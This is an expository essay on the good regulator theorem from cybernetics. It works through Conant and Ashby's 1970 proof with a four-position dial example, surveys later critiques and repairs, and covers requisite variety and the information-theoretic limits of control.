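# The good regulator theorem: does steering a system require a model of it?

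## What it means to regulate a system and to model it

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the science of control and communication that took shape in the 1940s. It is best known in the form given by the title of the paper that introduced it, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is whatever acts to keep things as someone wants them, so the claim, read literally, covers thermostats, brains and central banks. Conant and Ashby offered a proof of a more carefully qualified statement.

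In 1970 engineers were already modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banking centres. They hoped the models might help, but a sponsor could still dismiss the work as a waste of time. Conant and Ashby held that their theorem moved model-making "from optional to compulsory". The designer of an airport control system could then start by building a model without fearing that someone would later call it useless. Neurophysiologists stood to gain more, because the brain keeps its owner alive by regulating. It would therefore have to model its surroundings, and experimenters could look for that model. The theorem would also mean that no central bank could steer an economy well without a model of it.

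According to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*, Ashby (1903–1972) was a psychiatrist who developed his ideas in a private journal for relaxation, built the homeostat, an adaptive electromechanical machine, in 1948, and later joined the University of Illinois; Roger Conant, an information engineer there, later edited his papers as *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). The mathematician Norbert Wiener had named cybernetics and defined it as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) summarized this as "the art of steermanship" and wanted a single vocabulary for automatic pilots, the cerebellum and whole societies.

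### A heated room

In winter, a thermostat and a boiler keep a room warm. The *regulator* is the part that acts to keep outcomes as wanted, here the thermostat and the boiler it switches. The *steered system*, which Conant and Ashby call the "reguland", is what the regulator acts on, which in this example is the air, walls and furniture. A *disturbance* is anything that pushes outcomes away from what is wanted, such as a frost, an open door, or a dozen guests who warm the room. The *outcome* is what results, here the room's temperature. The *target* is the outcome, or set of acceptable outcomes, that the regulator is meant to bring about, such as any temperature from 20 to 21 degrees.

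The outcome depends jointly on what the regulator does and on the state of the steered system, meaning the condition it is in at the time. An hour of full heat that rescues the room in January makes it stifling in May. Conant and Ashby write this as a function, ψ, which takes an action *r* and a state *s* and gives an outcome *z*:

z = ψ(r, s)

A regulator does its job when, whatever the disturbance, its action combines with the state to give an outcome inside the target.

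One of Conant and Ashby's examples, an airport, has the same parts. The control tower is the regulator, the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel belong to the steered system, and snow and mechanical emergencies are disturbances. The division is less obvious in another of their examples, a hunter shooting at a pheasant. Only the variables in the hunter's brain count as the regulator, while the gun is part of the steered system, along with the bird. The boundary between the regulator and the steered system is partly the analyst's choice. One could equally assign the boiler to the steered system and count only the thermostat as the regulator.

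The target, by contrast, comes from outside the analysis, as Ashby made explicit in 1956. A cat must stay dry and a fish must stay wet, and one control mechanism must keep an incubating room hot while another keeps a refrigerating room cold. His book takes such goals as given and deals only with how to reach them despite disturbances.

### Acting on the cause or on the error

A wall thermostat measures the temperature of the room, so it doesn't respond to a frost until the room has begun to cool. A sensor on the outside wall could instead turn on the boiler as soon as the air outdoors turns cold, before the room cools. Conant and Ashby call the first kind of regulation error-controlled and the second cause-controlled.

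Their example is how a cow regulates its blood temperature. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production in the muscles and liver, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet when ice-cold air blows past the animal, a sensitive recorder in the brain shows the temperature rising with no fall beforehand. Nerves in the skin register the cold air and the body responds before the blood cools, so the reflex that responds to a fall in blood temperature serves only as a reserve.

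Ashby argued that a regulator working from error alone can never be perfect, because it gets information about the disturbance only through the outcome. The better it regulates, the less the outcome varies, and the less information it has to work from. A room temperature that hardly varies, for example, gives hardly any information about the weather. Conant and Ashby concluded that error control is "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation".

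That verdict is too harsh on the thermostat, and Ashby's 1956 book contains much of the argument in its favour. A room half a degree too cool is only a nuisance, and in systems of this kind small errors supply the information that prevents large ones. Error control also copes with causes nobody listed in advance. In Ashby's example, the body responds to a long shortage of oxygen by making more red blood cells, whether the shortage comes from heart disease or from living at high altitude, because the shortage itself sets off the response. A wall thermostat likewise reacts to an open door or a broken window, which an outdoor sensor would not detect.

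Acting on the cause requires more, and here a model begins to look necessary. The regulator needs a sensor for each cause that matters, and it must respond in time, as Ashby's mouse must reach its hole before the cat's claws land. Someone or something must also have correctly set how much heat to supply for a given frost.

### Entropy and mutual information

Comparing regulators requires a score, and Conant and Ashby mention three: whether the outcome always falls inside the target, whether its typical deviation on a numerical scale is small, and whether its entropy is small. They chose entropy, partly because it works even for outcomes that one can sort into kinds but not measure, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl.

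*Entropy* is a measure, in bits, of how spread out a set of possible outcomes is. For outcomes *z* with probabilities *p*(*z*), the formula is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose the weather puts the room into one of four equally likely states, according to how fast the room loses heat: mild, cool, cold or freezing. Without heating, the morning temperature would be 16, 12, 8 or 4 degrees respectively. Each outcome has probability ¼ and contributes ¼ × 2 = ½ to the sum, so the entropy is 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which outcome occurred. Now suppose a heater brings the room to 20 degrees every morning. The only outcome then has probability 1, so the entropy is zero.

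Zero entropy means only that the outcome is always the same, so a room stuck at 5 degrees all winter scores as well as one held at 20. Ashby had said that a good thermostat must hold the temperature within close limits and that those limits must be the desired ones, but entropy measures only how close the limits are.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. To calculate it, take the entropy of a variable and subtract the entropy that remains, on average, once the other variable is known:

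I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

Suppose a crude sensor has a single lamp that lights on cold and freezing nights and stays dark on mild and cool ones. If the four states are equally likely, there are 2 bits of uncertainty before anyone looks at the lamp. Looking leaves two possible states, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between lamp and state is 1 bit. A thermometer that distinguished all four states would give 2 bits, and a lamp stuck on would give none.

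Noise reduces the amount of information that gets through. In one of Ashby's examples, someone sends a stream of 0s and 1s in equal numbers, and one symbol in every hundred arrives wrong. The source supplies 1.000 bits per symbol, of which noise destroys 0.081 and 0.919 get through. The loss is much larger than one per cent because the receiver cannot tell which symbols are wrong. Counting correct symbols would be a poor measure of information, because a receiver who ignored the message and tossed a coin would be right about half the time and learn nothing.

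We can use these two quantities to state exactly something Ashby noticed about good regulators. He wrote that if he sat in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn, he could form no idea of the weather outside. The mutual information between the weather and the room's temperature would be zero. But a heater that holds a room at 20 degrees burns more fuel on a freezing night than on a mild one, so anyone who reads the fuel meter can work out roughly how cold it was. The regulator's action therefore carries the information about the weather that is missing from the room's temperature. This leads naturally to the idea that a good regulator must in some way mirror the thing it regulates.

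### Three meanings of "model"

Conant and Ashby found regulation easy to define but "model" hard. They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which nobody would dispute is a model, since every length shrinks by the same factor of about a hundred. A relief model of Switzerland usually exaggerates the heights, so its proportions are wrong, and a subway map gets only the connections right. They observe that such examples can continue "without the appearance of any natural boundary dividing model from non-model". The mathematical term *isomorphism*, which means roughly a similarity of pattern, doesn't help because it has also acquired many definitions. They admit that this much freedom would let someone make practically any claim true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions. They go on to pick one definition and defend it. When judging claims about regulators in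 general, it is safer to distinguish three senses of "model".

The weakest kind is the *mapping model*, in which the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, r = h(s). For example, a caretaker might follow a card that lists exactly one heating setting for each state: off for mild, low for cool, medium for cold and high for freezing. The function may assign the same action to several states, such as "off" for both mild and cool. It may even be constant, so a heater stuck on medium all winter qualifies. The definition doesn't concern what happens inside the regulator, so the caretaker need not understand heating.

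Another use of "model" requires the regulator to *carry information about the state*, meaning that the mutual information between its action and the state is greater than zero. The jammed heater is a mapping model but fails this test, because its setting is the same every night. A careless caretaker who picks a setting at random one night in ten still passes, although his actions are no longer a function of the state. So a regulator can meet either definition without meeting the other.

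The strongest sense is the *predictive model*, which lets one work out what would happen under different actions. For example, one could use it to predict how cold the room will be by morning if tonight is freezing and the heating stays on low. The caretaker's card can't be used for this, because it lists "high" against "freezing" and contains nothing about the consequences of "low". The prediction requires at least part of the function ψ, including its values for actions that nobody has taken.

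Ashby described a model of this kind in 1956. A heavy wheel, driven through a spring, turns in a trough of liquid that slows it down. If the components of an electrical circuit are adjusted to match the spring, the wheel and the friction, the circuit gives the same sequence of outputs as the wheel for any sequence of inputs. An engineer can try an input on the circuit to see how the wheel would move, even if the wheel is too massive to test or does not exist yet. Ashby compared this procedure to using a map.

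Three familiar objects illustrate how much these meanings differ. For an object that does not act, "the action" means what the object shows.

| Object | A function of the current state? | Carries information about the current state? | Can one work out what different actions would lead to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reading, for a room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Street map, for a driver in a town | Only as a constant | No | Yes, for where a turning leads; no, for delays |
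| Flight simulator, for an aircraft now in the air | Only as a constant, unless it receives live data | Only if it receives live data | Yes, within the range of conditions it reproduces |

The street map gets a "No", despite being full of facts about the town, because mutual information concerns things that vary. The streets stay the same from day to day, and although the cars move, the printed map is the same wherever they are. The simulator also lacks mutual information with the aircraft if it stands in a training hall with no link to it. But it goes further than the map in the last column, because a pilot can push the controls, add a crosswind and watch the consequences unfold over time.

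A driver needs to know where she is before she can use a map to choose a turning. Without the map, she can't tell where the next left goes, even if she knows her position to the metre.

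## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

The 1970 theorem concerns the mapping model, the weakest sense of "model". If a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, then some regulator that always responds to the same state with the same action does equally well. Conant and Ashby proved little more than this. The result is correct and its proof takes about a page, but it is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

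### The set-up and the theorem

The proof uses three variables: S is the state of the steered system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which the other two determine through the function z = ψ(r, s). Each state has a fixed probability p(s), which the regulator cannot change. The proof represents the regulator only as a list of conditional probabilities p(r | s), one for each pairing of an action with a state, and leaves out whatever process produces them. A caretaker who sets the heating to "low" on nine cool nights out of ten and to "medium" on the tenth has p(low | cool) = 0.9 and p(medium | cool) = 0.1, and so does a box of relays that does the same job.

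These probabilities fix how likely each outcome is. To get p(z), add up the probabilities of all the combinations of action and state that lead to z:

p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r | s), over all pairs (r, s) with ψ(r, s) = z

The entropy H(Z) then follows from p(z). A regulator is *optimal* if no other choice of p(r | s) gives a lower H(Z).

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator's action r is determined by the system's state s through a mapping h from S to R. That is, r = h(s), and every p(r | s) is either 0 or 1. They then restated this "somewhat less rigorously", calling the best regulator a model of its system because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

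### A dial with four positions

A small example shows what this amounts to. A dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and the pointer comes back to 0 after 3. A disturbance leaves the pointer at one of the four with equal probability, and that position is S. An attendant looks at the dial and turns the pointer forward by R steps, anything from none to three. The pointer ends up at

Z = S + R mod 4

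where "mod 4" means that counting past 3 starts again from 0. From position 2, for instance, three steps lead to position 1.

| The attendant's rule | Steps from positions 0, 1, 2, 3 | Final positions | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch the dial (R = 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 bits |
| Copy the position (R = S) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 bit |
| Bring it round to 0 (R = −S mod 4) | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
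| Bring it round to 3 (R = 3 − S) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 bits |

If she never touches the dial, it stays where the disturbance left it and all 2 bits of uncertainty remain. If she always turns it to 0, no uncertainty remains. All four rules are mappings from S to R, including the useless one at the top, so being a mapping doesn't make a regulator good. The theorem establishes only the converse, that a successful regulator is a mapping.

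### The proof

Most of the proof establishes the lemma that an optimal regulator can mix several actions in the same state only if they all lead to the same outcome.

To see why, suppose the attendant brings the dial to 0 as in the third row, except that when she finds it already at 0 she tosses a coin and, on tails, turns it one step. The pointer then ends up at 1 one time in eight and at 0 otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. If she turned the dial only a quarter of the times she found it at 0, the entropy would drop to 0.34 bits, and if she always left it there, the entropy would be zero. Each change lowers the entropy by moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one.

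The general argument is the same. Suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes z₁ and z₂. Label them so that p(z₁) is at least as large as p(z₂). Now take a small amount of probability Δ away from r₂ in that state and give it to r₁. The probability of z₁ rises by Δ, that of z₂ falls by Δ, and all the others stay put. Only two terms of the entropy change:

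−(p(z₁) + Δ) log₂(p(z₁) + Δ) − (p(z₂) − Δ) log₂(p(z₂) − Δ)

The derivative of this expression with respect to Δ is log₂[(p(z₂) − Δ) / (p(z₁) + Δ)]. The numerator is smaller than the denominator, so the logarithm is negative and the entropy falls as Δ grows. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator had already achieved the lowest possible entropy, which proves the lemma.

The last step of the proof removes any randomness from the regulator's choices. In any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome. Giving one of them probability 1 and dropping the rest therefore doesn't change the outcome probabilities, so the entropy stays the same. Doing this for every state leaves a mapping from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense".

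Conant and Ashby state the lemma for every state, though strictly it holds only for states with a probability above zero. If the dial never stops at 2, the attendant can plan any number of coin tosses for that state without affecting anything. This exception doesn't affect the theorem, because the last step of the proof removes those coin tosses too.

To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators give the same outcome probabilities p(Z). The dial example violates this assumption, because bringing the pointer to 0 and bringing it to 3 both leave zero bits of entropy but never produce the same outcome. The proof doesn't need the assumption. The lemma compares one optimal regulator with a slightly altered version of itself, and a drop in entropy would contradict the first one's optimality whatever other optimal regulators exist. The last step doesn't change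 p(Z). Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also judges the assumption unnecessary and proves a broader result without it.

So the proof works. The complaints are about what it assumes and about the words that Conant and Ashby wrapped around it.

### "Every" good regulator

Suppose the attendant can also turn the pointer by four steps, a full circle. When she finds it at 0 and wants it at 0, she can either leave it alone or turn it all the way round. If she tosses a coin to decide, the entropy is still zero, so she is an optimal regulator. But her action is no longer a function of the position, so she isn't a model of the dial by the paper's definition.

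Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on the theorem that some optimal regulators are not models, and they call all of these "unnecessarily complex". The word "every" in their title is therefore false by their own account. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024), a philosophical critique of the theorem and its successors, states the weaker claim that if any good regulator exists, there is one whose action is a function of the state.

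A decent defence of the 1970 paper is that the exceptions differ from the rule only by random choices, which a designer can remove without making the regulator worse. Conant and Ashby remark that the search for the best regulator is really a search among the mappings from S to R. With the original four actions, the dial has 4⁴ = 256 such mappings, four of which leave no entropy in the outcome, one for each final position. The designer therefore has a finite number of mappings to check, rather than the infinitely many ways to mix them at random.

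That reply is useful to someone building a regulator, but less so to someone studying one that already exists, such as a brain, because evolution may not have removed harmless randomness. Thobani points out that even for the builder, a noise-free regulator could take more work to design than one with some noise.

The qualification matters. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a critic's 2022 blog post, claims that the result holds for all optimal ways of acting, simple or not. A counterexample is an attendant who, when the dial is at 0, leaves it alone on weekdays and turns it a full circle on Sundays. Her action isn't random, but it depends on the day as well as on the dial.

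### The regulator already has the state

Writing the regulator as p(r | s) lets its action depend directly on the true state. Few real regulators have direct access to that state. Air traffic controllers, for example, have to work out where the aircraft are from radar echoes and radio messages.

The 1970 paper starts from a more demanding problem, in which the disturbance acts on the steered system and also reaches the regulator, which has to respond to it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a much-discussed post on the internet forum LessWrong, objects that Conant and Ashby then switch to a different problem without saying so. In the problem they solve, the regulator has perfect information about the state, so it is hardly surprising that it can do its best by following a fixed rule.

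Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't specify how information reaches the regulator, and they present this as an advantage. They argue that the proof therefore covers both a regulator that senses the cause of trouble directly and one that learns of it through the system it steers. But it covers both only if the regulator receives enough information to tell the system's states apart.

Wentworth himself gives the best defence. The proof still works if the regulator sees data X instead of the state S, as long as X always determines S. Suppose the attendant can't see the dial but has a complete record of the pushes that moved it. If she is optimal and does nothing needlessly complicated, she will make the same turn for all the different records that lead to the same position, so her action is a function of a position she has never seen. Wentworth thinks this is what Conant and Ashby had in mind, and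 it fits their original picture, with the disturbance as the data.

The repaired theorem is slightly more substantial than the original, but it still doesn't show that the attendant works out the pointer's position. She might look up the turn for each possible record in a book, without ever thinking about where the pointer is. The theorem shows only that she behaves like someone who first reconstructs the position and then forgets the record.

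The theorem also fails when the data leave any doubt about the system's state. In Harwood's example, the state is a string of ten bits, and the regulator observes only the first five. Most regulators have incomplete information of this kind, and the theorem needs a larger repair to cover them, which is explained below along with the problem over entropy.

### Predictable outcomes and good ones

The attendant who always brings the dial to 3 reduces the entropy of its final position to zero, so she counts as an optimal regulator even if that position opens a sluice and floods the town.

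In the 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby first require the outcome to fall inside a set of good events, and only later switch to minimizing entropy. A critic in the comments on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* illustrates a problem with this switch, using a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear the garbage will succeed on some days and fail on others, for reasons outside its control, so the state of the streets will vary. If the regulator does nothing, there will certainly be garbage every day. The idle regulator is therefore better by the entropy criterion, and because doing nothing is a function of the state, it even qualifies as a model of the city.

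One reply in the same discussion is that "good" here means good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby defined their terms openly. That is accurate, but the complaint then applies to the title instead of the proof. A more interesting reply, which Thobani credits to a reviewer in a footnote, is that Conant and Ashby may have believed that holding the outcome within narrow limits is the hard part and that where to put the limits is a matter of choice. This is right for the dial, since an attendant who can reliably bring it to 3 can reliably bring it to any other position t by using R = t − S. But the reply fails for the garbage, because filthy streets are the only outcome the regulator can guarantee. The defence therefore depends on whether the regulator can hold good outcomes as steadily as bad ones.

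Replying to a sceptic in the comments on his post, Harwood makes a weaker claim. He suggests that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, but not sufficient. A thermostat that lets a room vary between −25 and 75 degrees may keep the average temperature at 25, but a better one keeps the room close to 25.

The conclusion still holds if success is defined by the set of good events instead of by entropy, and the proof becomes very short. If every state has at least one action that leads to a good outcome, picking one such action for each state gives a successful regulator that is a mapping. The lemma no longer holds, however, because a target allows variation that minimizing entropy rules out. For example, a heater that chooses at random between actions leading to 20 and 21 degrees always stays within its target, even though the temperature isn't a function of the weather.

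Wentworth makes a different substitution, which deals with incomplete information at the same time. Give each outcome z a number u(z), its utility, that measures how good it is. On seeing data x, the regulator should take the action r with the highest expected utility:

Σ p(s | x) u(ψ(r, s)), added up over all states s

The data enter this formula only through the *posterior distribution* p(s | x), the probabilities of the different states given what the regulator has seen. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same choice in both cases, and responding differently would be needlessly complicated. Suppose a caretaker can see a warning lamp and a calendar, and the day of the week has no bearing on the weather. If the lamp is lit on both Tuesday and Wednesday, the caretaker should choose the same setting on both days.

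So every optimal regulator without such needless variation acts as a function of the posterior. It behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from the data, then chose its action using only those probabilities. When the data fully determine the state, the posterior assigns probability 1 to that state, and the result reduces to the earlier one.

### Does the repair work for entropy too?

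Wentworth wasn't sure. One can find the best action for each piece of data separately when maximizing expected utility, but not when minimizing entropy, because entropy depends on the overall distribution of outcomes across all cases.

Suppose the attendant can turn the dial by at most one step. She can no longer remove all the uncertainty. If all positions are equally likely, she can reduce it to 1 bit at best, in two ways. She can turn the pointer only when it is at an even position, so that it always ends up at 1 or 3. Or she can turn it only when it is at an odd position, so that it always ends up at 0 or 2. Whether she should turn it from position 0 therefore depends entirely on what she plans to do at positions 1, 2 and 3.

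The best rule also depends on the probabilities. Suppose the disturbance leaves the pointer at positions 0 and 1 with probability 0.4 each, and at 2 and 3 with probability 0.1 each. Turning from even positions now puts the pointer at 1 eight times in ten and leaves 0.72 bits, while turning from odd positions still leaves a full bit. If positions 1 and 2 are the common ones instead, the opposite rule is better by the same margin. Conant and Ashby mention this dependence in their last comment on the theorem. They say that if p(S) drifts slowly, the best mapping h will drift with it, and a changing system will need a changing model. The dial shows that h can change completely while the mechanism stays the same, so h doesn't represent the mechanism alone.

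Harwood showed that the interdependence causes no real difficulty. Suppose that on seeing data x a regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise, and keep its behaviour on all other data fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took r₁ on seeing x, and B the distribution if it always took r₂. Its actual distribution is the blend qA + (1 − q)B. Entropy is concave, meaning that a blend of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. So if A and B differ, at least one of them has lower entropy than the blend. If they are identical, the randomness doesn't affect the distribution of outcomes and can be dropped.

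The same reasoning applies when two sets of data lead to the same posterior. If the regulator responds differently to each, the effect on the outcome is the same as if it had chosen between the responses at random, so the regulator is either not optimal or needlessly complicated. Harwood's version therefore keeps the entropy criterion and allows incomplete information. It also drops the 1970 requirement that action and state determine the outcome exactly, so the outcome can depend partly on chance.

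Wentworth suggests in the comments that entropy is general enough to handle utility, because one can turn a problem about utility into one about entropy by attaching a string of coin tosses to each outcome, with more tosses for worse outcomes. Worse outcomes then bring more uncertainty, so a regulator that minimizes entropy will avoid them. Another commenter found that this needs a correction, because the entropy of the enlarged outcome also includes the spread of the original outcomes. With the correction, the number of tosses depends on how probable the outcome is, which the regulator itself changes. The tosses also break the 1970 assumption that action and state determine the outcome, and Wentworth agrees that the original proof doesn't cover the construction. It seems simpler to use utility directly when one cares about utility.

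### Is a function a model?

None of these repairs answers the oldest complaint, which is about the word "model". Wentworth points out that a regulator that simply outputs the state it receives would count as a model under the 1970 definition, however complicated the steered system is. The attendant does this in the second row of the table, where she copies the dial's position. Her action carries all 2 bits of information about the dial, the most any action could carry, but it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the outcome that the rule R = −S removes. Cancelling a disturbance requires the right response to the state, which may not be a copy of it.

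A constant action is the other extreme. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green so steeply contoured that every putt rolls into the hole. The putter can be at any angle from 60 to 120 degrees without affecting the result, so the golfer leaves it at 63. The regulation is successful, since the outcome has zero entropy. The fixed angle counts as a function of the hole's position, but it doesn't represent that position in any interesting sense.

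The example is a bigger problem for the theorem than Thobani suggests. He takes the fixed angle to be the simplest regulator, but the proof's kind of simplicity is only an absence of randomness. A golfer who uses a different set angle for each hole, for no reason, is equally simple in that sense. The 1970 criterion therefore doesn't distinguish variations in response that matter from those that don't.

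A defender could answer that the golfer has nothing to regulate, and that where the disturbance does matter, a constant action won't be good enough, so the regulator will have to distinguish between states. This is true of the dial. To leave no entropy with the four original actions, the attendant needs a different turn for each position, so anyone who watches her hand can tell where the pointer was. But this link between success and information about the state comes from the way the dial works, not from the theorem. Finding out how much information a regulator needs in general takes a different kind of result.

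Even a regulator that distinguishes all the states may be unable to predict anything. The attendant could work from a card that reads "0, 3, 2, 1", found by trial and error. Conant and Ashby would count the card as a model because it works. They write that success in regulation implies that someone must have built a sufficiently similar model, either deliberately or just by gradually improving the regulator. This makes the link between regulating and modelling certain, but it also means the link reveals very little about what is inside a regulator.

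Harwood describes all these theorems, including his own, as behavioural, meaning that they constrain how a regulator's actions relate to its inputs but not its internal structure. He accepts that a good regulator is equivalent to one that models the probabilities of the states, so long as "equivalent" refers only to inputs and outputs. Thobani holds that a model should also make predictions that represent variables in the steered system and that the agent can use to guide its actions. Wentworth too regards the minor repairs as preliminaries, and adds conditions under which a regulator has to store something that deserves to be called a model.

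### "Isomorphic"

In the abstract of their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby write that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". "Isomorphic" is a stronger word than the theorem uses.

In group theory, where the term began, an isomorphism matches the elements of two structures one to one and preserves their operations, so that combining two elements and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating them first and then combining. A *homomorphism* also preserves the operations, but its matching need not be one to one. Conant and Ashby give these definitions correctly. They also quote a version for machines, in which corresponding inputs take two machines through corresponding internal states to corresponding outputs. A machine that met this definition would be a model in a serious sense, because one could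 run it to see what the other machine would do.

What they go on to prove is their equation 8:

ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i

Here i is an input that reaches both the regulator and the steered system, σ(i) is the state that input produces in the system, and ρ(i) is the regulator's action. The equation requires only that the state determine the action. Different states can share the same action, and the equation contains no operation or change over time that the mapping from states to actions would have to preserve.

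*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* points out that a constant function is therefore "isomorphic" to every function. The relation is not symmetric, though the post mistakenly says that it is transitivity that fails. If a first thing is a function of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is a function of the third, so the relation is transitive. Symmetry fails for the caretaker whose card lists "off" for both mild and cool nights, because the weather determines the setting but nobody can recover the weather from the setting. A true isomorphism would work in both directions, and the post suggests that this may be closer to what Conant and Ashby wanted to show.

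Conant and Ashby say they use "isomorphism" in the sense of equation 8, and for the dial, the mapping happens to be one to one. But someone who reads only the abstract will take the word in its ordinary sense, which makes the claim false.

### Readers of the title

The mathematician John Baez got stuck when he tried to work through Conant and Ashby's paper for a blog post in 2016. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Wentworth's post, he found nonstandard uses of basic notation and no clear statement of what the theorem assumes or concludes, so he worked out his own guess at its central idea. Wentworth wrote that the paper has possibly "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The commenter who quoted Baez noted that the paper had 1,317 citations by then, and guessed that readers had seen the confident title and the citation count and assumed that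 somebody else had checked the proof.

Thobani lists researchers who have relied on the theorem. Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada, writing in 2013 about how people think ahead, cited it as proof that a brain needs internal models to regulate its interactions with the environment well. Piantadosi cited it in 2021 as showing that a good regulator must contain a model whose dynamics mirror those of the system. In 2020 Atkeson told incoming robotics students that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model, citing the theorem as a reason. In machine learning, *Good regulator theorem* (2021), a short note on what the result means for systems that learn by trial and error, reports that people usually take it as a strong argument for giving such systems an explicit model. The note examines that argument but acknowledges relying on a tutorial instead of the original paper.

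Seligman and his colleagues go wrong by applying the theorem to predictive models, meaning inner representations with which a person can form expectations and simulate possible futures. The theorem provides, at most, a rule that gives one action for each state. Brains may well contain predictive models, and there is plenty of other evidence to consider, but a reflex that fires the same way every time meets the 1970 definition just as well. Conant and Ashby made the same mistake at the end of their own paper, where they declared that nobody could any longer question "whether the brain models its environment: it must".

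Some arguments that cite the theorem don't depend on it. A comment on Wentworth's post describes how Frith and Metzinger used it. In their argument, a person who wants to avoid punishment is in effect trying to regulate how society behaves towards them. To do that well, the person needs an internal model of what society wants. This model may then begin to regulate the person, which could explain why people punish themselves. The commenter thought that some form of this argument was still plausible and that the mathematics had little to do with it.

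Harwood values the theorem because he is interested in what optimization involves in general, and reducing entropy is one part of that. A commenter objected that the theorem leaves out time and that its regulator gets no feedback from the outcome, and pressed him for a practical system it describes. Harwood replied that it is a toy model and that he doubted he could find an example that would meet every objection.

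## How much information steering requires

An attendant who always brings the four-position dial to 0 needs 2 bits of information about where the pointer was. The 1970 theorem gives no such figure, but other results address how many bits a regulator needs rather than whether it is a model. That number depends on how much the regulator could achieve without observing the system.

### The law of requisite variety

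Ashby worked out the basic limit in the 1950s and called it the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that under any one action, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. A regulator with only two actions can then at best halve the number of outcomes, so sixteen possible disturbances leave at least eight outcomes.

The same law has a version in bits. Let D be the disturbance, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which the other two determine. Then:

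H(Z) ≥ H(Z | R)

H(Z | R) = H(D | R)

H(D | R) = H(D) − I(D; R)

The first line holds because learning the action can't, on average, make anyone less certain of the outcome. The second uses the condition on outcomes: for a given action, each disturbance has an outcome of its own, so uncertainty about one is uncertainty about the other. The third is the definition of mutual information. Together they give:

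H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R)

With 4 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of information, at least 3 bits of uncertainty remain. Suppose a dial has sixteen equally likely positions, numbered 0 to 15, and a lamp lights when the pointer is anywhere from 8 to 15. An attendant who sees only the lamp can turn the pointer back eight steps whenever it is lit. The pointer always ends up between 0 and 7, which leaves exactly 3 bits of uncertainty, and no other way of using the lamp would leave less.

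A regulator can fall short because it receives too little information or has too few actions to choose from. Its action can't carry more information than the regulator receives, and the same limit applies to a person who steers by an AI system's summary. The action also can't carry more bits than the number of available actions allows. The attendant who could turn the four-position dial by at most one step had only two actions, so he or she could never remove more than 1 of the dial's 2 bits.

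The law fails where a single action already brings different disturbances to the same outcome, as on the golfer's steeply contoured green.

### Earplugs and headphones

Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it, since the foam is the same whether a train or a lorry is passing. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with microphones and play an inverted copy that largely cancels it, so their output carries a great deal of information about the sound outside. Because both devices reduce noise, a reduction is evidence of information only if it is greater than the best earplugs could provide.

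Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, made this comparison exact. A *blind policy* is a way of acting that uses no information about the system's current state; engineers call it open-loop control. Let X be the state before the regulator acts, A its action and X′ the state afterwards. The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and it obeys:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

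Here ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution of states. Randomizing doesn't help a blind policy, because some fixed action always does at least as well as a mixture.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a proof that sorts occasions by the action taken. Consider only the occasions on which the regulator took one particular action. Within that group the action never varies, so the regulator did no better than a blind policy that always takes it, starting from whatever mix of states the group contains. Entropy within the group can't have fallen by more than ΔH_blind. Averaging over all the groups gives:

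H(X′ | A) ≥ H(X | A) − ΔH_blind

Since H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′ | A), and H(X | A) equals H(X) − I(X; A), the bound follows.

If each action only rearranges the states, as turning a dial does, a blind policy can't reduce entropy. The blind term is then zero, and the bound becomes Ashby's law in different notation. Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is of this kind. A switch is on or off with equal probability, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. A sensor that is wrong once in a hundred readings, like Ashby's noisy channel, supplies 0.919 bits of information. The switch's final position then has an entropy of 0.081 bits, the minimum the bound allows.

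The blind term can also be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, so uncertainty increases if the regulator doesn't observe the system. Touchette and Lloyd calculated that if every available action doubles these differences at each step, the regulator needs at least 1 bit of information per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

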